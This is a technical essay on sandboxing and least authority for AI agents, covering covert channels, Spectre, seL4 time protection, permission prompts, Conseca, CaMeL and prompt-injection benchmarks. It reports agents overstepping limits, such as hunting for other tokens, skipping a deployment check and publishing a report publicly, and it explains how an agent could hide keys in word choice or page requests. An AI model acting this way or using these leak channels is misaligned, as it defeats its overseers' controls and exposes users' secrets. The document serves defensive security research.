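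The two explanations differ less in practice than they seem to, because competent configuration now means assuming that an agent will attack whatever it can reach. A private package server was a reasonable precaution against careless downloads. If an agent might search that server for flaws, it is safer to copy the necessary packages into each container beforehand and run no live server, though the agent then can't install anything its operator failed to foresee. Codex's cloud version takes a similar approach to secrets, removing them before the agent starts.

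OpenAI has made a similar tradeoff. It removed Artifactory from the affected research environment, and it now bars its riskiest workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. It also requires them to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, because it assumes that any one of these protections may fail.

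## Information leaks through permitted and unintended channels

Each of the break-ins in 2026 needed a fault in the boundary, such as a kernel flaw, a vulnerable package server or an open network. Confidential data can also leave a sandbox that works as designed. A program can hide the data in output it has permission to produce, or signal it through hardware shared with other programs.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers leaks through both permitted and unintended channels. Lampson wanted to stop any borrowed program, which he called a service, from passing the customer's data to the program's owner, even if it was written to leak. He noted that a customer who gets wrong results can at least show them as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

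### Storage, the bill and the system load

A storage channel is anything the system stores that the service can change and its owner can observe. Files are the obvious case, but file locks also work. Suppose the system stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A service with only read permission can then send data to its owner. It opens the file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing, which fails if the bit is 1. Two more files serve as clocks that signal when each side is ready.

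The bill is a legitimate channel that can leak data, because the service's owner has to receive a copy and the service can encode data in the amounts. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

A covert channel uses something nobody intended to carry information. For example, the service might alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program measures how fast the machine responds. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that later writers also call storage channels covert, and call the use of legitimate channels "information hiding".

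Unintended channels are easy to overlook. Millen had just proved that an experimental security kernel satisfied a standard model for protecting classified data when the kernel's designer described a leak. A process handling secrets could use up the disk quota, and a less trusted process could detect this. The proof was valid but missed the leak because the model didn't represent the quota.

### Lampson's rules

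Lampson first required that a confined program remember nothing between calls. Otherwise, it could save the customer's data and hand it over when its owner next called it. He then gave four rules:

- **Total isolation.** The program calls no other program. This is sufficient but impractical, because it rules out calls to the operating system, and even sharing the processor involves the operating system.
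- **Transitivity.** The program may call others if they are either trusted or confined too. By this rule, OpenAI should have confined its package server along with the agents, unless it could trust the server not to relay anything for them.
- **Masking.** The customer determines everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the amount, and the service may only accept or refuse the job. (If it sees the data before deciding, a refusal can still carry one bit.)
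- **Enforcement.** The operating system makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses.

Lampson acknowledged that enforcement might be expensive. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much each covert channel carries.

### The arithmetic of a slow leak

A channel with a capacity of C bits a second carries at most C × T bits in T seconds. Even a slow one can leak an encryption key:

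| Capacity | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Most it can leak in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits a second | 7 hours 7 minutes | 108 bytes |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 10.8 kilobytes |
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 1.08 megabytes |

The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, suggested treating 100 bits a second as a high rate for a leak because many terminals ran at that speed. Millen objected that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits a second and are nearly unavoidable. He also noted that a person's most valuable information may be a short key.

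Noise slows a leak without stopping it. If the receiver misreads each binary signal with probability p, independently of the others, information theory gives the capacity per signal as:

```
1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

With p = 0.4, the receiver misreads four signals in ten, and each signal carries about 0.029 bits. At ten signals a second, a sender who repeats and encodes the message well can still transmit a 256-bit key in about 15 minutes.

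### Lipner on the price of hiding time

Two years after Lampson's note, Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation replied in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. He proposed closing storage channels with the rules for secrecy levels, which prevent information from flowing from a higher level to a lower one. It was harder to stop a program from signaling to its author by varying its use of resources, which the author could detect with a clock.

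His remedy was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's own activity, so that other programs' load would not affect the time it sees. However, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, notes that users can also judge time from outside the system. A person with a wristwatch can tell that an answer came late.

Lipner concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University, 2007). The penalty arises because computers share resources to avoid leaving them idle. If ten programs share a processor and each gets a fixed tenth of its time, none can detect how busy the others are, but when only one has work to do, nine tenths of the processor's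 time is wasted.

### What Spectre changed

For decades, using a covert channel usually required an attacker to plant a program that would find the secret and send it. Spectre, a family of attacks published in 2018, could make a non-malicious program send the secret.

Modern processors guess which instructions a program will need next and start on them early. If a guess turns out wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work has already changed which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory. A typical attack works like this:

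1. The victim program checks that a position in a list is valid before reading from it. The attacker supplies an invalid position and gets the processor to guess that the check will pass.
2. The processor reads a secret byte from beyond the end of the list and uses its value to choose another memory location to load.
3. The processor discovers its mistake and discards both results. The second location stays in the cache.
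4. The attacker measures which location now loads quickly, and works out the byte from that.

The victim's code contains the correct check, and the program never officially reads the secret. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) compares the wrongly executed code to a confused deputy, because it uses the victim's access to memory on the attacker's behalf.

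In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2018) read the entire memory of a test program this way and showed that JavaScript on a web page could use the method to get around a browser's sandbox. Spectre therefore weakened isolation that relies on checks within a single process. Reviewing a program for malicious code could no longer establish that it would not leak information.

### Time protection in seL4

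Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) tried to close such channels in seL4, a capability kernel whose developers had already proved it free of storage channels. In *Time Protection*, they divide programs into domains that must not communicate, and give each domain its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel. When the processor switches domains, the kernel clears the smaller caches and prediction tables inside the processor core. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the clearing time would itself reveal what the previous domain had done.

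To test this, they wrote a sender and a receiver that cooperated to leak data. In one test, the sender signalled through its choice of system calls, and the receiver measured which parts of the cache the kernel had used. This carried 395 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under a second. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, using a processor of the open RISC-V design with a new instruction for clearing the core.

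The table gives estimated leakage in thousandths of a bit per signal. An estimate below the threshold in the last column is consistent with no leak.

| Channel | Unprotected | Protected | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel code, x86 | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First-level data cache, x86 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache, x86 | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Shared kernel code, RISC-V | 9.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

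The second-level cache on the x86 processor still leaked. Ge and colleagues attributed this mainly to hardware that fetches data in advance, which the kernel could not reset. They treated any leak under one thousandth of a bit per signal as closed or negligible, including the 0.6 thousandths for shared kernel code. If that 0.6 were a real signal, the original test's rate of 500 signals a second would leak 0.3 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes. Whether that is negligible depends on how long the sender can run.

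The protection slowed programs far less than Lipner had feared. A benchmark sharing a core with an attacking program ran at most 5.5 per cent slower, and some benchmarks ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. But these tests of programs taking turns on one core left out the memory bus, which programs on different cores can use to signal to each other. Preventing this requires running only one domain at a time across the whole machine. For a cloud company that rents cores to different customers, that would bring back much of the performance loss Lipner feared.

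The proof is also incomplete. Buckley and colleagues proved that a kernel prevents these leaks if the hardware meets a written specification and each domain accesses only its own memory partition. They had not yet proved that seL4's code meets the memory condition, and they assumed a single core and no permitted communication between domains. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that the original plan for extending seL4's proofs broke more than 685 of them, besides those the group had already repaired. Safe copying between domains, which a useful system would need, added roughly 19 to 34 per cent overhead per page of memory.

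Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that software can't close every channel on the x86 and Arm processors the group tested, because they lack instructions to reset some of their internal state. RISC-V prototypes have these instructions. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) closed every channel they measured on a faster type of core, though they ran it on a programmable test chip at 50 MHz.

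### The channel an agent has permission to use

Ge and colleagues did not try to stop covert channels between virtual machines in a public cloud. They considered it impossible because the machines can communicate with the outside world anyway. Most AI agents are in a similar position, since an agent that is allowed to message strangers can leak information in those messages without using a covert channel such as the cache.

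If the mail assistant's reply to the supplier can contain 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 64, it can carry up to 12,000 bits. The 395-bit-a-second cache channel takes about half a minute to carry that much. A 256-bit key fits into 43 characters, which the assistant could paste at the bottom of the reply, disguised as a reference number.

A filter that looks for keys would catch some of this, but the assistant could also encode data in its choice of words. If a letter has 32 places where either of two phrases would do, it can carry 32 bits, and eight such letters can carry the key. Pictures can hold more. Millen mentions hiding a message in the two lowest-order bits of each pixel, where nobody would notice the change, and a picture of a million pixels could hold 250 kilobytes that way. These figures are upper limits, and a given model may be unable to use such codes reliably, but if nobody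 checks the letter, the model could include the key without encoding it.

An agent can send data out through the arguments it passes to tools that appear only to read. A web search sends the query to the search company, and a request for a web page sends the address to whoever runs the site. Opening a file for reading transmitted data in a similar way in Lampson's lock example. OpenAI's agents used directory names on a package server to transmit data.

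Suppose the harness removes all free text from web requests and lets the agent fetch only 1,024 fixed pages on one site. Each choice of page still carries up to 10 bits to the site's owner, so 26 requests are enough to leak a 256-bit key. Fetching all the pages in advance, in a fixed order, would close this channel, because the requests would no longer depend on anything the agent had read.

Whether an output leaks information also depends on who receives it. The summary of today's mail goes to the user, who already has the right to read all of it, so a secret in the summary isn't a leak unless the user passes it on. Restrictions are worthwhile mainly on outputs that reach somebody else.

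### Restricting the answers

To send b bits in one answer, an agent needs a different answer for each of the 2^b possible messages. If the harness permits only N different answers, 2^b can't exceed N, so one answer carries at most log2 N bits. A series of k answers carries at most k log2 N bits.

In the earlier example, the supplier asks whether to ship 40 boxes or 400. If the harness accepts only those two answers and writes the rest of the letter itself, the content of the reply carries one bit. If the assistant may also stay silent, the three possible outcomes carry 1.6 bits. If it must answer but may choose any minute within an hour, the 120 combinations of answer and time carry 6.9 bits. The harness can remove this extra capacity by requiring an answer and sending it at a set time. It also has to limit the number of replies, since 256 such replies can carry a 256-bit key.

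Adding permitted answers costs little. Going from two to a thousand raises the limit from 1 bit to about 10. An order form with a quantity up to 9,999 and a delivery date within a year carries about 22 bits. One free-text field of 35 characters, at 6 bits each, adds 210 more, so a single comment box can undo the restriction on everything else. (Some agent designs apply a similar restriction to what one model run may pass to another.)

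A limit of a few bits protects large secrets, such as keys, documents and customer lists, but not a secret that fits within the limit. If the supplier wants to know whether the user would accept a higher price, one bit is enough to reveal the answer. A restricted answer can also be wrong, since a sentence planted by a stranger can still change 40 to 400. Lampson's masking rule deals with both problems if the user chooses the number and the harness writes the letter, but then the assistant contributes nothing to the decision.

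Restricting the assistant's answers also makes it less useful when something unexpected happens. If the supplier writes that only 35 boxes are left, or offers a different model at the same price, neither "40" nor "400" is a sensible answer, and the assistant can't ask a question or explain the user's needs. The designer can add an option that refers the message to the user, which tells the supplier little if the harness sends the same acknowledgement every time. As the correspondence becomes more varied, the assistant has to choose that option more often, and the user has to write more letters.

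## Why least authority is harder to specify for an AI agent

We could give the mail assistant exactly the 21 references it needed because we had fixed its task in advance. A real user's requests change, and somebody has to draw up a new list for each one. The principle of least authority requires the list to match the task but gives no method for determining what the task needs. Engineers who confined ordinary programs could rely on four regularities that agents mostly lack.

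### How an agent's needs differ from a program's

An ordinary program's code shows what access it needs. Tcpdump's developers knew that it opens a packet device and writes to a terminal, and anyone else can run it and record what it uses. An agent's harness runs the same code whether the user asks for a summary or a purchase, so the code doesn't show what access the agent needs. That depends on the request, and sometimes on material the agent has yet to read. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in a manager's e-mail. Until somebody opens that e-mail, nobody can tell whether the tasks involve checking a calendar or paying an invoice.

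A program's past runs are also a good guide to its next one. A monitoring tool can learn which system calls a web server normally makes and flag unfamiliar ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that such learned profiles may work better than their own method where events are as predictable as system calls. But an agent that deleted forty newsletters yesterday at the user's request should not be allowed to delete anything today just because it did so before. An agent's calls can also vary between runs of the same task. Goel's agent, for example, used the shell in four runs out of ten.

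When the kernel refuses a program's request, the program usually prints an error and exits, or follows a fallback its programmer wrote. When a harness refuses an agent's call, the refusal goes back to the model as text, and the model proposes something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. After an authentication error, one agent searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, so it reran the command with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. OpenAI's agents similarly turned to a package server when they could not connect to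 the internet directly.

None of these cases involved an attacker. They show that a designer can't judge permissions one at a time, because the agent may use any permission it still has as a substitute for one it was refused. The agent's persistence is also useful when a refusal was a mistake. Claude Code's automatic mode returns each refusal with an instruction to look for a safer way, and stops the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

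The last difference is that most programs produce output in a fixed format for a known purpose, though compilers are an exception, since people run what they produce. An agent's output may be code that a build system executes with wider privileges, advice that a user follows, or instructions for another agent. A list of the agent's own permissions omits everything the build system, the user or the other agent can do on its behalf. Anthropic points out that when one Claude agent delegates work to a second, the instruction arrives where the user's request would normally be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the task at the moment of delegation.

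### Excess and shortfall

Let N be the set of permissions a task needs and G the set somebody grants. The grant can be wrong in two ways:

```
excess    = G − N    (granted but not needed)
shortfall = N − G    (needed but not granted)
```

The minus sign removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. A perfect grant leaves both results empty.

The mail assistant's original task needs 21 permissions, one for each of its references. The token, which lasts the whole session, grants 9,980 unneeded permissions to read or delete messages. It also lets the assistant send any message, although the task requires only one reply.

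Now suppose the supplier's message refers to "the terms we agreed in March", which are in an old e-mail. The task needs 22 permissions, and the 21 references fall short by one. The harness might try to anticipate this by adding the supplier's ten most recent older messages. If the March terms are further back, the grant is then too large and too small at once:

| Grant | Excess, original task | Shortfall, original task | Excess, March terms needed | Shortfall, March terms needed |
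|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session-wide token | 9,980, plus other sending | 0 | 9,979, plus other sending | 0 |
| 21 references | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 references and ten older messages | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Counting permissions is crude, because permission to delete one contract may matter more than permission to read a thousand newsletters. N also depends on how the agent does the task. An agent that edits files through the shell needs the shell, while one that uses a file-editing tool does not. When Goel restricted the tools in that scenario to an approved list, unnecessary shell use fell from four runs in ten to none, and completed tasks fell from seven to six. A difference of one run is too small to prove anything, but a shortfall would also be expected to reduce the number of completed tasks.

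Users tend to widen an agent's permissions because they notice a missing permission much sooner than an excessive one. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do practically anything the shell can.

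### One grant for every task

The oldest way to choose G is with a fixed profile, as in the default settings of Codex and Claude Code's sandbox. To avoid a shortfall, the profile must include everything any of its tasks needs. The excess for each task is then whatever the other tasks need and it does not. If the mail assistant's tasks include summarising mail, answering it and clearing out newsletters, its profile must include nearly everything the token permits.

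Fixed permission profiles suit software with a narrower job than an AI agent's. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a library that is not allowed to make system calls and can write only to a memory area supplied by its caller. That rule can stay the same for years, but a rule about sending files to GitHub can't, because the same command may publish harmless code or a secret key.

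### Asking the user

An approval prompt lets G start small and grow when the agent needs more. If the user judged every request correctly, G would end up equal to N. In practice, users approve almost everything. Anthropic's earlier approval rate for Claude Code was 93 per cent, and its August 2026 figure was 97 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention. Anthropic therefore tested attention directly.

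A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own to protect, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its automatic mode. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout the session. The likelier explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it.

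Users pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans. Asking once about a whole task's permissions may therefore be better than asking fifty times about single commands.

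In the automatic mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material its tools return, so neither can mislead it. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053).

It does less well when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and on 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's own staff. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them:

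| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage nearly eliminates the shortfall but more than doubles the excess. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier had trouble working out N from a short request, which a longer list of dangerous commands would not fix.

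### Conseca

Conseca, the system that Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google, has a model work out the permissions before the agent starts:

1. The user makes a request.
2. A separate policy model receives the request, the tools' documentation and trusted context, which is information the developer believes attackers can't influence. In the prototype this includes e-mail addresses, mail categories and the names of files and directories, but not the contents of messages.
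3. The policy model writes a rule for each tool, with a reason in plain English.
4. Ordinary code compares every call the agent proposes with the rules. It either runs the call or returns the reason for refusing it, so that the agent can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work e-mails and answer any urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her employer and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting mail, because the task doesn't involve deletion.

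Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 file and e-mail tasks, running each five times with an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Fixed, no changes of any kind | 0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

Under the strict fixed policy, the agent completed no tasks because every task required writing something. Under Conseca and the looser fixed policy, it failed some tasks because steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before filling it, were blocked and it did not find another way. A more resourceful model might have completed those tasks under the same rules.

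Conseca's advantage over the looser policy was security. The experimenters planted an e-mail from an employee that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent e-mails. The test used a single planted message and tasks that the experimenters wrote themselves, so it demonstrates the idea but can't establish a failure rate. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, has since added a Conseca setting, which is off by default according to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify.

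### Code analysis with per-call sandboxes

A policy that limits tool use depends on accurate information about what the tools do. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, built a prototype to control tools with effects that their descriptions omit. For example, a tool described as writing a file might also report the file's size to an outside server. Permission to use that tool gives an agent authority to send data over the network, which nobody could learn from the description.

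Unlike the agent's needs, a tool's possible effects can be read from its code. The prototype analyses the code without running it and lists every kind of effect it finds, such as writing files or using the network. This analysis can't determine which file the tool will write, because the path arrives only with the call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that receives new limits with each call, such as "write only inside the workspace". The analysis also checks that no effect bypasses its sandbox and that the tool can't alter the limits. For a tool on someone else's server, the full design needs special hardware to confirm that the server runs the analysed code.

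The experiment replayed recorded sessions with Claude models in three scenarios. Each had one version in which the tools did only what the user intended and one with an unwanted effect:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with per-call sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

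In one scenario, the agent copied a configuration file into a project and later published the project. The fixed sandbox allowed publication whether or not the file contained a secret key. The prototype could hide the file or block the network only when the file contained a key.

However, the prototype assumed an "oracle" that always supplied the right policy. The experiment therefore shows that the method can enforce a correct G for each call, but not how to obtain one. The analysis works for tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which many tool developers use.

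### Risk-aware causal gating

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, derive the grant by calculation, without asking a model. Each tool has a hand-written contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. Software searches for the best chain of tools from the current facts to the goal and shows the model only the next step. A risky tool stays hidden until its authorisation is among the established facts:

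```
visible = tools t in the next step where
          risk(t) is low, or authorisation(t) is already established
```

Suppose the user wants to answer Dana's e-mail about the budget. The chain of steps is search, read, draft and send, and the software offers the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user only wants a summary, the chain doesn't include sending, so the software never offers that tool. When an authorisation is missing, the software offers a tool that can establish it, such as a confirmation step. If no such tool exists, it requests outside help.

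The search adds up the cost of each step and a penalty for risk. The penalty is 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high, multiplied by an adjustable weight. The weight determines whether the software accepts a longer chain to avoid a dangerous shortcut.

The paper measures both errors. Unauthorised exposure, a form of excess, counts risky tools shown to the model without authorisation. The over-block rate, a form of shortfall, is the share of tasks that fail because a necessary tool never appeared. On 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools, a weight of 2 produced neither error. A weight of 0.5 also kept unauthorised exposure at zero but caused half of the tasks that needed a risky tool to fail.

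Seven commercial and open models then faced injected instructions to use risky tools. With a filter that checked only the chain of steps, they made the injected call in 25 per cent of trials, and with the authorisation check they never did. We can learn little about the models from these figures, which were identical for all seven. The 25 per cent is the share of tasks that Iyer and Suresh Babu built with a dangerous shortcut, and a model can't call a tool that the harness withholds. They have not yet tested the method on anyone else's benchmark.

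When the injected text could forge the authorisation, the rate went back to 25 per cent. The method therefore depends on who can establish each fact, and the paper's own contracts show how hard this is to decide. They let the tool that reads an e-mail establish that the user has approved deleting it. The paper specifies that such facts come from verified metadata or explicit user action, but metadata that identifies a message's sender can't show whether the user wants to delete the message.

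The method also controls access only to whole tools, so once the sending tool is visible, the model can still fill in a wrong address or harmful text. Someone also has to express the user's request as a formal goal, which the experimenters did by hand for every task. For a free-form request, this step raises the same difficulty as writing a policy.

### When the policy model is wrong

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that Conseca uses one language model to protect another. They argue that the policy model is vulnerable to the same attacks as the agent, and that Conseca's guarantees depend on assuming the policy model is safe. They add that a hijacked agent could work out what the policy allows and cause harm through steps that each look acceptable.

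Tsai and Bagdasarian anticipated part of this objection. The policy model never receives message contents, so a sentence planted in an e-mail can't reach it. This is a good answer to the extent that the trusted context can be trusted. But the prototype treats file names as trusted, and a stranger can choose the name of an attachment that the user saves. Tsai and Bagdasarian also mention that an e-mail address could contain instructions. Villa and colleagues recommend a separate, isolated model for checking policy changes in Progent, a similar system, so they can't object to every use of a model for this purpose.

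Isolation doesn't prevent honest mistakes, so Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on the written reasons to catch them. An expert can audit these, and a user can approve them before the task starts. But a rule may not match its reason. In their example policy for Alice, the stated reason is that recipients must be work colleagues, but the printed rule looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept a longer domain that begins the same way and belongs to somebody else. A user who read only the reason would approve it. Asking users once per task should cause less habituation than asking about every command, but the Conseca experiments didn't test whether users notice bad policies or how often the model writes them.

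The objection about sequences also holds, as Tsai and Bagdasarian concede. Their rules check each action separately, so a policy that permits one e-mail also permits a flood of them. But the objection applies equally to policies that people write. A hijacked mail assistant can stay within its 21 references and still order 400 boxes. ControlValve, another system that Villa and colleagues discuss, has a model list the permitted sequences of calls in advance, but if the list is too permissive, unwanted sequences remain possible for the whole task.

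Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with hand-written ones. Suppose a person sets a fixed limit L, the model writes a policy P for each request, and the harness grants only what both allow:

```
G = L ∩ P
excess     is at most  L − N
shortfall  =  (N − L) together with (N − P)
```

However badly the policy model errs, it can't give the assistant more authority than the fixed limit, L, allows. For the mail assistant, L might permit reading any message and sending one reply to someone the user has written to before, but no deletion. If the model mistakenly allows everything, the assistant can read 4,980 messages it doesn't need and write to the wrong acquaintance, but it can't delete anything. If the user asks the next day for newsletters to be deleted, no policy from the model can allow it, and the user has to raise the limit.

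## Keeping untrusted text from directing an agent's tools

A well-chosen grant limits what the mail assistant can do, but strangers can still influence what it does within that limit. If a planted sentence makes it order 400 boxes instead of 40, every permission check still passes. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 restrict this influence by keeping strangers' text away from the model that chooses the tool calls, or by checking where the contents of each call came from.

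### One stream of text

A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so the name never becomes part of the command. A language model receives instructions and tool results joined by the harness into a single sequence of tokens, and it computes its output from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and nothing in the computation forces the model to treat the text after a marker only as data. Models learn in training to give some parts more weight, but this learned behavior can fail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text and not in another.

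*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared defences that rely on learned behaviour, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tools. Pairing each of its 97 ordinary tasks with every one of its 35 attack goals in the same set of tools gives 949 attack cases, though some tests use an older set of 629. With GPT-4o and no defence, 58 per cent of the planted instructions succeeded. Marking the untrusted text reduced this to 42 per cent, and repeating the user's request after it to 28 per cent. A separate detector reduced it to 8 per cent, which is still a risk because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. With the detector, the agent also completed only 41 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 83 per cent.

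*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes the stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, the input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

### Labels for sources and readers

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, offers a way to enforce such a rule. Every value has a label that records who may have influenced it and who may read it. When a program combines two values, the result has the sources of both, but only the readers they have in common:

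```
sources(x with y) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)
readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Suppose only a message's sender and recipients may read it. The supplier's message then has the readers {user, supplier}, and the stranger's has {user, stranger}. A text based on both messages has two outside sources, and only the user may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the source and reader labels with a policy.

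Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities miss some implicit influence, then proposed tracking provenance. Under this approach, if one model both reads a stranger's message and chooses the tool calls, every later call must be labeled as influenced by the stranger. The remedy is to have one model choose the calls before another model reads the message.

### The parts of CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes giving tools to a privileged model that never sees untrusted text and leaving that text to a quarantined model with no tools. The weakness is in the data that passes between them. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. A sentence planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model then sends the document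 there, even though its plan was correct.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds labels to fix this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts work together:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables, which the privileged model never sees.
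3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and specifies the type of answer, such as an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its Sources and Readers, and works out the tags of each new value from the values behind it.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their tags. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The policy for changing a password, for example, requires the new password to come from a trusted source.

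### The supplier reply, line by line

Suppose the user writes: "Summarise today's mail and answer orders@supplier.example. We need 40 boxes." The privileged model might produce this program:

```
1  mails   = get_todays_mail()
2  summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", mails, str)
3  show_user(summary)
4  asked   = [m for m in mails
              if m.sender == "orders@supplier.example"]
5  answer  = ask_quarantined("Reply to this. We need 40 boxes.",
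                             asked, str)
6  send_email(to="orders@supplier.example", body=answer)
```

The policy for sending mail has two conditions:

```
allow send_email(to, body) if
    to came from the user, and
    to is among the readers of body
```

Line 1 fetches the 20 messages, and the interpreter tags each with its sender as a source and its correspondents as readers. The privileged model wrote `m.sender` in line 4 without seeing any messages, so it needed an exact description of what the mail tool returns.

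In line 2, the quarantined model reads the stranger's sentence about forwarding bank messages. It may write "forward all bank messages" into the summary, but the interpreter stores that as text and does not execute it. The summary depends on all 20 messages, so only the user is permitted to read it. Line 3 is allowed because it shows the summary to the user.

Line 4 keeps only the supplier's message, provided the mail server has verified the senders' addresses. Line 5 produces an answer whose source is the supplier and whose readers are the user and the supplier. At line 6, the interpreter sends the reply because the recipient's address came from the user's request and the supplier is allowed to read the body.

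Suppose the privileged model had mistakenly written `mails` instead of `asked` in line 5. The answer would then depend on everybody's mail, so only the user would be allowed to read it, and the policy would block line 6. The policy would also block line 6 if the program had extracted the recipient's address from a message, which closes the gap in Willison's original pattern. The harness can prompt the user to approve a blocked call.

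CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning", but the tags its developers call capabilities differ from the capabilities discussed so far. A reference to a message both names it and lets its holder read it, whereas a tag describes a value's history and grants no authority. The interpreter has the authority to use every tool, and the policies determine when it may do so. If a tool has no policy, the tags don't restrict it unless the system refuses such calls by default, whereas a tool can't be called at all without a reference to it. A harness could combine the two methods by giving the interpreter only the 21 references from the earlier design and using tags to control what flows between them.

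### What AgentDojo shows about CaMeL

With GPT-4o, CaMeL has a published attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it completed 53.6 per cent of ordinary tasks, a figure they took from the published results because they could not fully reproduce them. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

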